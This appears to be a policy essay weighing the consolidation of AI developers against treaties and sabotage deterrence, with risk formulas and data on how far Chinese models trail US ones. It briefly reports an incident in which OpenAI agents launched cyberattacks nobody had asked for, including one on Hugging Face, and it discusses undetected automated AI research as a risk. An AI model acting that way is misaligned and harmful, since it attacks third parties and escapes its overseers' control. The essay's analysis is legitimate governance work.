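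But the United States could also delay. Suppose that a year of safety work would cut its own risk to 5%, and that China had a 4% chance of getting there within the year. The combined risk would be 4% + 96% × 5%, or 8.8%, so waiting would be safer than building at once even for a government that feared a Chinese victory as much as extinction. If China's chance were 6%, the combined risk would be 10.7%, and building at once would be safer.

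## The case for binding or deterring the outsiders

In the last example, even a small rise in China's chances made building immediately the safer choice. A government in that position might gain more by lowering those chances than by merging its own companies. It could try to bring China into a common regime, or it could threaten to sabotage any Chinese bid for dominance and expect China to make the same threat.

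### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but other countries didn't, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The treaty would therefore bind both countries and give them ways to stop everyone else.

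The ban goes further than consolidation, because even the two leaders would have to give up their frontier projects. It might still lead to consolidation later, since one possible condition for lifting it is a cautious development project under global monitoring.

The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, open its code and data to inspectors, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can already download, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

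Members would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s and place it in a facility open to inspection. The definition also counts memory and network links, which makes it harder to split a cluster into exempt pieces. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Someone who stayed just under the limit and used the chips at high efficiency could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP, which inspectors ought to see, in about a week, but a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years.

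### Where to set the threshold

Other proposals would allow much larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the MIRI draft with three of them: *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The last column of the table shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach the threshold for each ban, on the same assumptions as the earlier example.

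| Proposal | License or monitoring from | Ban above | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None specified | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 8 years |

*A Narrow Path* would license developers, require approval before large training runs and make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. A few licensed companies could keep building large models under these rules, so the plan is closer to a consolidation regime than the MIRI draft is. It and Aguirre's proposal also limit processing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second (roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s). A training cluster held to the lower limit would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would matter more than the ban.

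The MIRI threshold is low enough to forbid training runs of a size that companies have already completed. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^27 FLOP now.

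The draft also bans work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, so that its threshold stays useful for longer.

The ban on research is probably the least developed part of the plan. In a reply to critics, MIRI admits that it has no precise definition of the banned research and hasn't settled on a way to verify the ban. Limits on chips wouldn't be enough. An early study that MIRI cites found that about two-thirds of recent innovations had needed less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments, and the treaty wouldn't monitor experiments that small.

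MIRI would therefore also monitor the researchers. It guesses that if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate. Monitoring researchers depends on humans doing the research, and MIRI concedes that verification would be harder if AI systems did it. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a new model can be used to help develop the next one, which suggests that this concern is no longer remote.

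### The charge that China would cheat

MIRI's answer is that other countries could probably catch China cheating, and that they would respond so harshly that cheating wouldn't be worth it.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips already in use are harder to find. Governments would search sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. These methods work better on large sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

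MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and hopes that this would be too few for a dangerous project. If a cheating government linked 10,000 hidden chips, it could break the 10^24 FLOP limit in three days but would need eight years to reach 10^27. With 500,000, it could reach 10^27 in about two months. Hidden chips would wear out over time, but a secret project might finish before enough of them failed to stop it.

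The draft's rules for surprise inspections also have a weakness. An Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, and a member with credible evidence of a violation could act without the Council's approval, but this means the treaty ultimately relies on force to deal with cheating by a great power.

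MIRI openly describes the arrangement as "verification at gunpoint". It expects that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would threaten to destroy other countries' data centers unless those countries proved they weren't building it. It also expects these leaders to spend billions on better inspections if the existing ones proved too weak. The argument is convincing for leaders who share MIRI's fears, but much less so for those who think the danger is small or distant.

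### Countries and groups that refuse to join

Coalition members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, but could keep using their own chips under supervision. If a non-member worked toward superintelligence anyway, the draft envisages sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone.

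In a separate post on non-members, MIRI argues that the treaty could work without every country joining, because few outsiders could get enough chips. It admits that research outside the coalition might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. It also worries that researchers would move to non-member countries, so members would forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere.

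A reader of MIRI's reply to critics asked how the treaty would stop a Latin American drug cartel that bought up chips the ban had made useless and hired disaffected researchers. A member of the team answered that most chips would still have legal uses, so there would be no glut of cheap ones. He also thinks that few people have the necessary skills and that most of those who do would refuse, but he called the problem "non-trivial".

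Members would promise not to treat a proportionate strike under the treaty as aggression, but a country that refused to join would not have promised this. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for using force the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the attacks on Iran's nuclear program, with the Stuxnet computer worm and then with airstrikes in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built them despite sanctions. These cases suggest that the coalition could coerce a weak outsider, but they give little reason to think it could safely bomb a nuclear-armed one.

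Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. In mid-2025, they judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. MIRI's *Summary* replies that political will is often missing until something changes suddenly, such as a near miss or a surge of public concern. It suggests that the two governments first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up direct channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

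Smaller steps are easier to agree on, but they would leave every developer free to continue for now. Meanwhile, chips would spread and algorithms would improve, making the full treaty harder to enforce by the time governments were ready for it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for deterring outsiders who won't accept a treaty. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

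*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts, much as *The Manhattan Trap* does, that if a state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would try to stop it, because they would be in danger whether it kept control of its AI or lost it. They could secretly degrade its training runs, attack it with malware or strike its data centers. If each state expects this response, none should try to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this situation.

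*The Manhattan Trap* treats the threat of attack as a reason not to start a national superintelligence project. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that such a project would be a mistake, but they think the threat could keep the peace if states managed it well. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would keep the peace, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and states will break a treaty backed by neither verification nor the threat of force. The MIRI draft provides both, so only the point about armed forces clearly counts against it.

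MAIM would not reduce the number of developers. American and Chinese companies could all keep developing AI, as long as none of them bid for dominance. It also would not deter terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping advanced chips and model weights away from them, much as governments do with the materials for nuclear weapons.

The more a government hopes to gain from building superintelligence, the more reliable the sabotage has to be to deter it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values success at 10 and a wrecked project at −5. It will be deterred only if the chance of sabotage is above about 67%. If it values success at 100, the chance has to be above about 95%. Superintelligence could be an enormous prize, so a threat that works most of the time might not be enough. A government that also feared losing control would be easier to deter, but Hendrycks and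 colleagues think competition could push officials to accept a risk above 10%.

### Whether the threat would work

Rivals can't sabotage a project they don't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites could easily spot a Manhattan Project for AI, and recommend that states give each other some visibility into their data centers. But a satellite can't show whether a building full of chips is answering customers' questions or developing the next model.

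This matters most for what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year, and a rival that took three months to notice would have missed two and a half years of progress. The copies could run in existing data centers, so rivals might see no new construction.

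Sabotage also needs a trigger, and AI research can become automated gradually, which is harder to recognize than a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI only assists, but a company that removed its human researchers gradually might never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. They recommend "clearly communicated escalation ladders", so that each state knows which actions would bring which response. They also describe choosing thresholds as an open-ended problem with no final solution. A treaty could help by setting a threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, but a state that used that threshold as a trigger today would have dozens of targets.

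The last worry is that sabotage could start a war. A state whose data center had been attacked might retaliate, especially if it had been training an ordinary commercial model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and their proposed responses begin with covert operations. These measures would limit the damage from one attack, but the victim might still retaliate.

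Their own historical examples are ambiguous. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Both cases show that fear of a rival's weapon can lead people to consider an attack. But neither attack took place, and both rivals got their weapons. A government planning a superintelligence project might reasonably conclude that its rivals would hesitate too.

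### Better inspections expose more secrets

The MIRI treaty and a well-managed MAIM both require states to learn a lot about each other's data centers. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that getting better at gathering this information can make an agreement harder to reach.

His main example is the 1963 negotiation over a complete nuclear test ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have given reassurance, but also opportunities to spy. The two countries never agreed on a number, which was not their only disagreement, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

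An AI inspector would face a similar problem. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, the inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing. The same facts could reveal how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models.

Daley expects a cycle in which a state that fears spying gives inspectors less access, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them extract secrets from the same data, including records collected years earlier.

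The MIRI draft would soon face this problem because it requires its technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China without filtering. The draft restricts how inspectors handle training data and allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive military sites, but the lighter inspections would reduce access to some of the places rivals worry about most.

The trade-off may be even worse for MAIM, because a saboteur can also use openness about data centers to choose targets. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of their treaty is that registered chips would be easier to disable, but chip owners might see that as a reason not to register them.

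Daley proposes inspection systems that reveal only whether a state is complying, and that let the state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He writes that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. He also wants experts from both sides to test what the tools can detect and what they leak before governments commit to negotiating positions. The precedent is a group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Daley says that would be too long for AI.

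Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle rather than end it. He doesn't estimate how strong the cycle would be, and MIRI would probably reply that governments afraid of extinction would accept being spied on. But Daley has a much weaker bargain in mind than MIRI does, in which both countries keep building and only declare their large training runs. Even then, he thinks a leader that expected a lasting advantage from staying ahead would have little reason to join.

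## How remaining attempts reduce the benefit: a model with numbers

If outside developers won't join an agreement, a country that consolidates still faces the risk they add. Its benefit from consolidating then depends on how many critical attempts the outsiders make and how dangerous each one is. The short formula below shows how much this matters, using only inputs invented for illustration, because nobody has measured the chance that a critical attempt fails.

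### The formula

Suppose developers at home make n critical attempts, each with a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and outsiders make m attempts, each with a probability q. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, their chances of ending safely multiply. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n × (1 − q)^m.

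This example assumes five home attempts with a 5% risk each and three outside attempts with an 8% risk each, on the guess that outsiders are less careful. All five home attempts end safely with probability 0.95^5, or 77.4%, and all three outside attempts with probability 0.92^3, or 77.9%. The probability that all eight end safely is the product, 60.3%, so the total risk is 39.7%. The table shows how the total risk changes with the number of attempts.

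| Home attempts (5% each) | Outside attempts (8% each) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 22.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 39.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 26.0% |
| 0 | 3 | 22.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 37.4% |
| 1 | 6 | 42.4% |

Without outside attempts, going from five home attempts to one cuts the risk of catastrophe by 78%. With three outside attempts, the same step cuts it by only 35%. The reduction in percentage points shrinks much less, from 17.6 to 13.7. Preventing a failure at home helps only if no outsider causes a catastrophe anyway. The chance that none does is 77.9% here, so the country keeps 77.9% of the percentage-point reduction.

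Opponents of consolidation can correctly cite the 35%, and supporters the 13.7 points. The 13.7 points are probably the better guide to whether consolidation is worth its drawbacks, because they measure how much danger it removes.

No purely domestic policy could bring the total below 22.1%, the risk from the outsiders alone. With 20 outside attempts, perhaps because someone had leaked a model's weights, the total would fall by only 3.3 points, from 85.4% to 82.1%.

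Consolidation also makes little difference if every attempt is very dangerous. At a 90% risk per attempt, both at home and abroad, it would lower the overall risk by about 0.01 percentage points, because the four remaining attempts would almost certainly include a failure. This may help explain why MIRI, which is very pessimistic about present methods, wants a ban rather than a single careful project.

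### How many induced attempts cancel the gain

Consolidation removes four home attempts in this example, which multiplies the chance of a safe outcome by 1/0.95^4, or about 1.23. Each induced outside attempt multiplies it by 0.92. The gain is gone when k induced attempts satisfy

0.92^k = 0.95^4, which gives k ≈ 2.5.

For small risks, the break-even number of induced attempts is approximately the number of home attempts removed times p, divided by q, which here is 4 × 5% / 8% = 2.5. Two induced attempts would therefore leave a small gain, and three would make the country worse off than before. The break-even point depends on how risky the outsiders are, but not on how many there were to begin with. If induced attempts carried a 20% risk each, a single one would slightly more than cancel the gain.

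Consolidation could also lose its benefit without inducing any new attempts, if the existing outsiders became more careless. With three outsiders, the gain disappears when the risk of each rises from 8% to about 14%. With ten, a rise to about 10% is enough because the small increases add up. If consolidation induced one new attempt in addition to the original three, a rise to about 11% for all four would cancel the gain.

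Outsiders might become riskier even if they didn't react to the consolidation. Amodei argues that companies adopt safety techniques that their competitors publish, and that responsible practices spread because they help a company attract staff. If four home developers closed, some of the techniques that outsiders would have copied might never exist. A merged project could also publish its safety work, but it might be too secretive. The effect on Chinese developers depends on whether they copy safety techniques as readily as they copy methods that make models more capable.

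### Attempts that are not equally risky

The five home developers won't all be equally careful. Suppose their risks are 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, which still average 5%. With the three outsiders included, the total risk before consolidation is 39.9%. Consolidation lowers it to 22.9% if the safest home developer survives, but only to 29.1% if the riskiest does. A government that kept whichever company had the most capable models might therefore give up about six percentage points of risk reduction, if that company was also the riskiest.

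The surviving project might also make more than one attempt. If it used the chips of all five companies to make three attempts at 5% risk each, the total risk would be 33.2% and the gain would be 6.5 points, less than half the gain from one attempt. If it made only one attempt, some gain would remain unless the risk of that attempt reached 22.6%, more than four times the risk at each company it replaced.

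These figures are a partial answer to Amodei's objection to fixed odds. The formula works with any probability for each attempt, and people can change those probabilities through care, regulation or extra time. But even if home developers reduced their own risk to zero, the 22.1% risk from outsiders would remain.

### Shared causes of failure

Independence between attempts is probably the least realistic assumption. Developers read the same papers, hire from each other and use similar methods to train their models. If a shared method has a hidden flaw, several attempts could fail for the same reason.

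Suppose there is a 20% chance that the standard way of controlling advanced AI has such a flaw. If it does, each attempt has a 25% chance of failing; otherwise, none fails. The average risk per attempt is still 5%, but removing attempts has a very different effect than it does when attempts are independent. The table compares the two cases, assuming that home and outside attempts carry the same risk.

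| Number of attempts | Total risk if independent | Total risk with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33.7% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 13.7% |
| Points saved by going from 8 to 4 | 15.1 | 4.3 |

If the flaw exists, four attempts already have a 68% chance of producing a failure, and doubling them to eight raises that only to 90%. If the flaw doesn't exist, cutting attempts has no benefit. Most of the reduction in risk therefore comes from eliminating the last few attempts. Going from four attempts to none would lower the risk by 13.7 percentage points, three times as much as going from eight to four. In the running example, three of those last four attempts are foreign, so shared causes weaken the case for consolidating without binding outsiders and strengthen the case for binding them.

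The break-even point stays the same when all attempts are alike: four induced attempts cancel four removed ones, whatever the correlation.

Home developers may also resemble each other more than they resemble, say, a foreign military project. If only the five home attempts share the flaw, and the three outside attempts are independent at 8% each, consolidation cuts the total from 34.0% to 26.0%, a drop of 8 points instead of 13.7.

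There is some evidence of shared causes. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. These incidents are consistent with a common flaw in how companies train and test agents, but they are weak evidence about critical attempts because all of these companies could detect the problem and respond to it.

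If the flaw is shared, finding it matters much more than reducing the number of developers. Finding and fixing it before anyone made a critical attempt would remove the whole 18%, as long as outsiders adopted the fix.

### Late attempts and protection by the leader

The formula gives an outside attempt next year the same weight as one in ten years. It also doesn't specify the period over which attempts are counted. If outsiders made three attempts every year at 8% each, the chance of at least one failure would be 22% after one year, 39% after two and 71% after five. Over a long enough period, consolidation only delays failure unless something eventually stops the attempts or makes them less dangerous.

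A successful leader might do the latter, since its AI could help repair software before a rogue system attacked it, or detect a dangerous system early. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. If such protection halved each outsider's risk to 4%, the total risk after consolidation would be 16.0% instead of 26.0%. The critic who made the urn argument doubts that a few months' head start would achieve this.

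Protection takes time to build and install, so the leader must divide its lead between extra caution before its own attempt and putting defenses in place afterward. Suppose it is seven months ahead and the defenses would take six months. It could then spend only one month on extra caution. If it spent all seven, it would reach the critical level at the same time as the outsiders, with no defenses ready.

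### The "extra year or two"

In his September essay, Amodei says he thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He dismisses earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but he calls today's models a gold mine of insight.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind. If American developers took an extra year to reach the critical level and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese developers would get there five or six months before them. If the Americans took two extra years, the Chinese developers would be about a year and a half ahead.

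They might slow down too. If the American lead is L months, and a delay of D months at home also delays the outsiders by a fraction f of that time, the leader stays ahead as long as

D × (1 − f) < L.

With a seven-month lead, the United States stays ahead after a one-year delay only if the delay also holds Chinese developers back by more than five months (f above 42%). A two-year delay would have to hold them back by more than 17 months (f above 71%).

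ChinaTalk expects Chinese developers to slow somewhat if American ones do, because following American developers saves them effort, and concludes that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers would trail by 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow, which would cover one extra year but not two. But they have already closed about half of that gap by following, so preventing them from following now wouldn't give American developers a 13-month lead at the start of a slowdown.

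According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. In an interview the day after the essay appeared, he called the possibility that China and other adversaries would not slow down the "hardest dilemma" in his proposal, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), citing CBS News.

Part of his answer is to lengthen the lag. He wants the United States to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wants to stop unauthorized distillation and keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The last of his three steps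 is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

These two parts of the plan may conflict. Exame reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War manual and said its real purpose was to contain Chinese AI. Export controls could lengthen the lead by months, raising L, but also make China less willing to slow down, lowering f.

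The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the group believes many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". The group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. It would resume research only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

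Lifland also reports a forecast for Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Based on these medians, which have wide uncertainty, the delay would fit within a lead of six or seven months but provide less than half of one extra year. Anthropic's own voluntary version, a 14-day wait, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it lasted throughout the period.

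### Racing to the Precipice

So far the risk of each attempt has been an assumed number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead derives it from competition, by modelling how many precautions a team would take if precautions slowed its work.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Differences in capability mostly decide the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

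Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the others. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the benefit is εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway. Since each team wins with probability 1/n, that cost is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

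s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety, and a greater role for skill raises it.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where each team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
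|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster in every row, and so does halving the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge. However, more teams can be slightly safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

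In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety. This raises a concern about treaties and deterrence schemes that rely on states inspecting each other's data centers. But the result applies only to teams that act separately. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would in a race.

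Outsiders reduce the benefit of consolidation here in much the same way as before. With no information, μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, cutting the home teams from five to one while three outside teams remain lowers the risk from 75% to 50%. Without the outside teams, the one remaining home team would have nobody to race and no reason to skimp on safety.

A change in enmity could cancel even that gain. Safety in the no-information case depends on e and n only through their product, so halving the number of teams does nothing if it doubles the enmity. Eight teams with an enmity of 0.5 and four with an enmity of 1 both have a 50% risk. The model assumes that all teams dislike each other equally, but American companies probably mind losing to each other less than the United States minds losing to China. If so, a merger of American companies would remove some of the milder rivalries but not the strongest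 one.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A merger then makes the leader more careful if its closest rival was domestic, as in the earlier case of an American company two months ahead of another and eight months ahead of China. If the closest rival is foreign, merging with domestic rivals changes little unless pooling chips lengthens the lead.

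Unlike the urn argument, this model has a single draw, because only the winner builds an AI. Extra teams make that draw more dangerous instead of adding more draws. If both effects are real, consolidation reduces the number of attempts and may also change p and q, for better or worse. The percentages mean little, since nobody knows how to measure μ or e. The more recent model by Roussel and colleagues also lets states pause, which the teams in this model cannot do.

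### Quantities in dispute

People who would consolidate at home, people who expect this to backfire, and people who would bind or deter outsiders disagree mainly about these quantities:

- The risk of each home attempt, p. The case for consolidating at home is best when p is substantial but well short of certain failure. Hadshar and Davidson think the danger from misaligned AI is fairly low, while MIRI thinks it is very high.
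- The number and risk of outside attempts, m and q. Someone who favors consolidation can accept a few moderately risky outsiders. Someone who expects many of them, or very reckless ones, will care more about a treaty or a threat.
- How many attempts consolidation would induce, and how much haste it would add. In the example, the people who expect a backlash are right if there are three or more new attempts, or if the risk of each existing outsider rises above 14%.
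- How far failures share a cause. The more they do, the less a country gains by closing some developers while others continue.
- The lag, L, and the share of any home delay that outsiders also suffer, f. Amodei hopes to lengthen the lag enough to slow down safely, while the AI Futures Project thinks the necessary delay is much longer than any lead the United States will have.
- How much protection a successful leader could give everyone else before outsiders caught up. Davidson is more hopeful about this than the critic who made the urn argument.
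- The chance that an agreement or a threat of sabotage would stop outside attempts. In the example, stopping all three would cut the risk from 39.7% to 22.6% even if every home developer carried on, which is slightly more than consolidation achieves. Doing both would cut it to 5%.

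## How closely Chinese developers have followed the US frontier

The lag, L, is one of the few disputed quantities that people regularly measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines each model's results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have held the top score since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

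The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China throughout that period. But the lag is a poor measure of how well the restrictions work, because the rules changed often and Chinese companies usually had some legal way to get computing power.

### Chip rules and Chinese models, 2022 to 2026

The first broad US controls, in October 2022, required companies to get a license to sell China any AI chip that was very fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. This stopped sales of Nvidia's H100 to China, so Nvidia offered Chinese customers the H800, a version with slower links. In October 2023 the US government stopped considering link speed, so the H800 needed a license too.

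In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. DeepSeek says it trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until the 2023 rule. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and many people concluded that China had caught up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that conclusion was only half right, because almost two years later Chinese models were still about six months behind the best American ones.

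Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic but had plenty of fast memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticizes officials for taking months to act on warnings about chips of this kind. The government required a license for the H20 in April 2025 and reversed course that July. In December, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a successor to the H100.

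This easing seems to have had little effect. Tom's Hardware reports that American regulators require Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. A company that obeyed both governments could not use the chips anywhere. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market. China does not appear to have received anything close to the three million H200s in 2026 that the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had warned about. The think tank had said that many chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

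In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put Chinese models' lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The blogger scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Moonshot chose those tests, but K3 also came third in an independent ranking, behind the same two models.

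By autumn the gap looked wider again. Epoch put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November the US government restricted the rental of advanced chips in other countries, which had become an important source of computing power for several Chinese developers.

### Why the measures disagree

Published estimates compare different things, and some aren't measured in months. The table lists the main ones with the chip rules in force at the time of each.

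| Period | Estimated gap | What it compares | Chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Best Chinese and American models, general ability (Epoch) | H100 restricted; H800 legal until October 2023; H20 legal for most of the time after |
| Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | Cyber tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | H20 restricted from April to July |
| Early 2026 | 4 months on average | Best open-weight and closed models (Epoch) | H200 sales possible but few |
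| June 2026 | 6% | Leaderboard performance (Bloomberg Intelligence) | Same |
| July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | Same |
| Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch) | Same |
| Late November 2026 | Up to 9 months | A projection (Tom's Hardware) | Large rentals abroad need a license |

How far behind a Chinese model appears depends on whether the gap is measured in months or in points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind. It scored 6.1 points, or 4%, below GPT-5.4 Pro, the best American model then available.

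The 4% gap means very little because the zero point of Epoch's scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 100 from every score would raise the gap to 11% without changing how capable the models are. The five-month gap is easier to interpret, but it only measures how long ago American models were at K2.6's level. Moonshot could take much longer than that to match GPT-5.4 Pro if its supply of chips shrinks.

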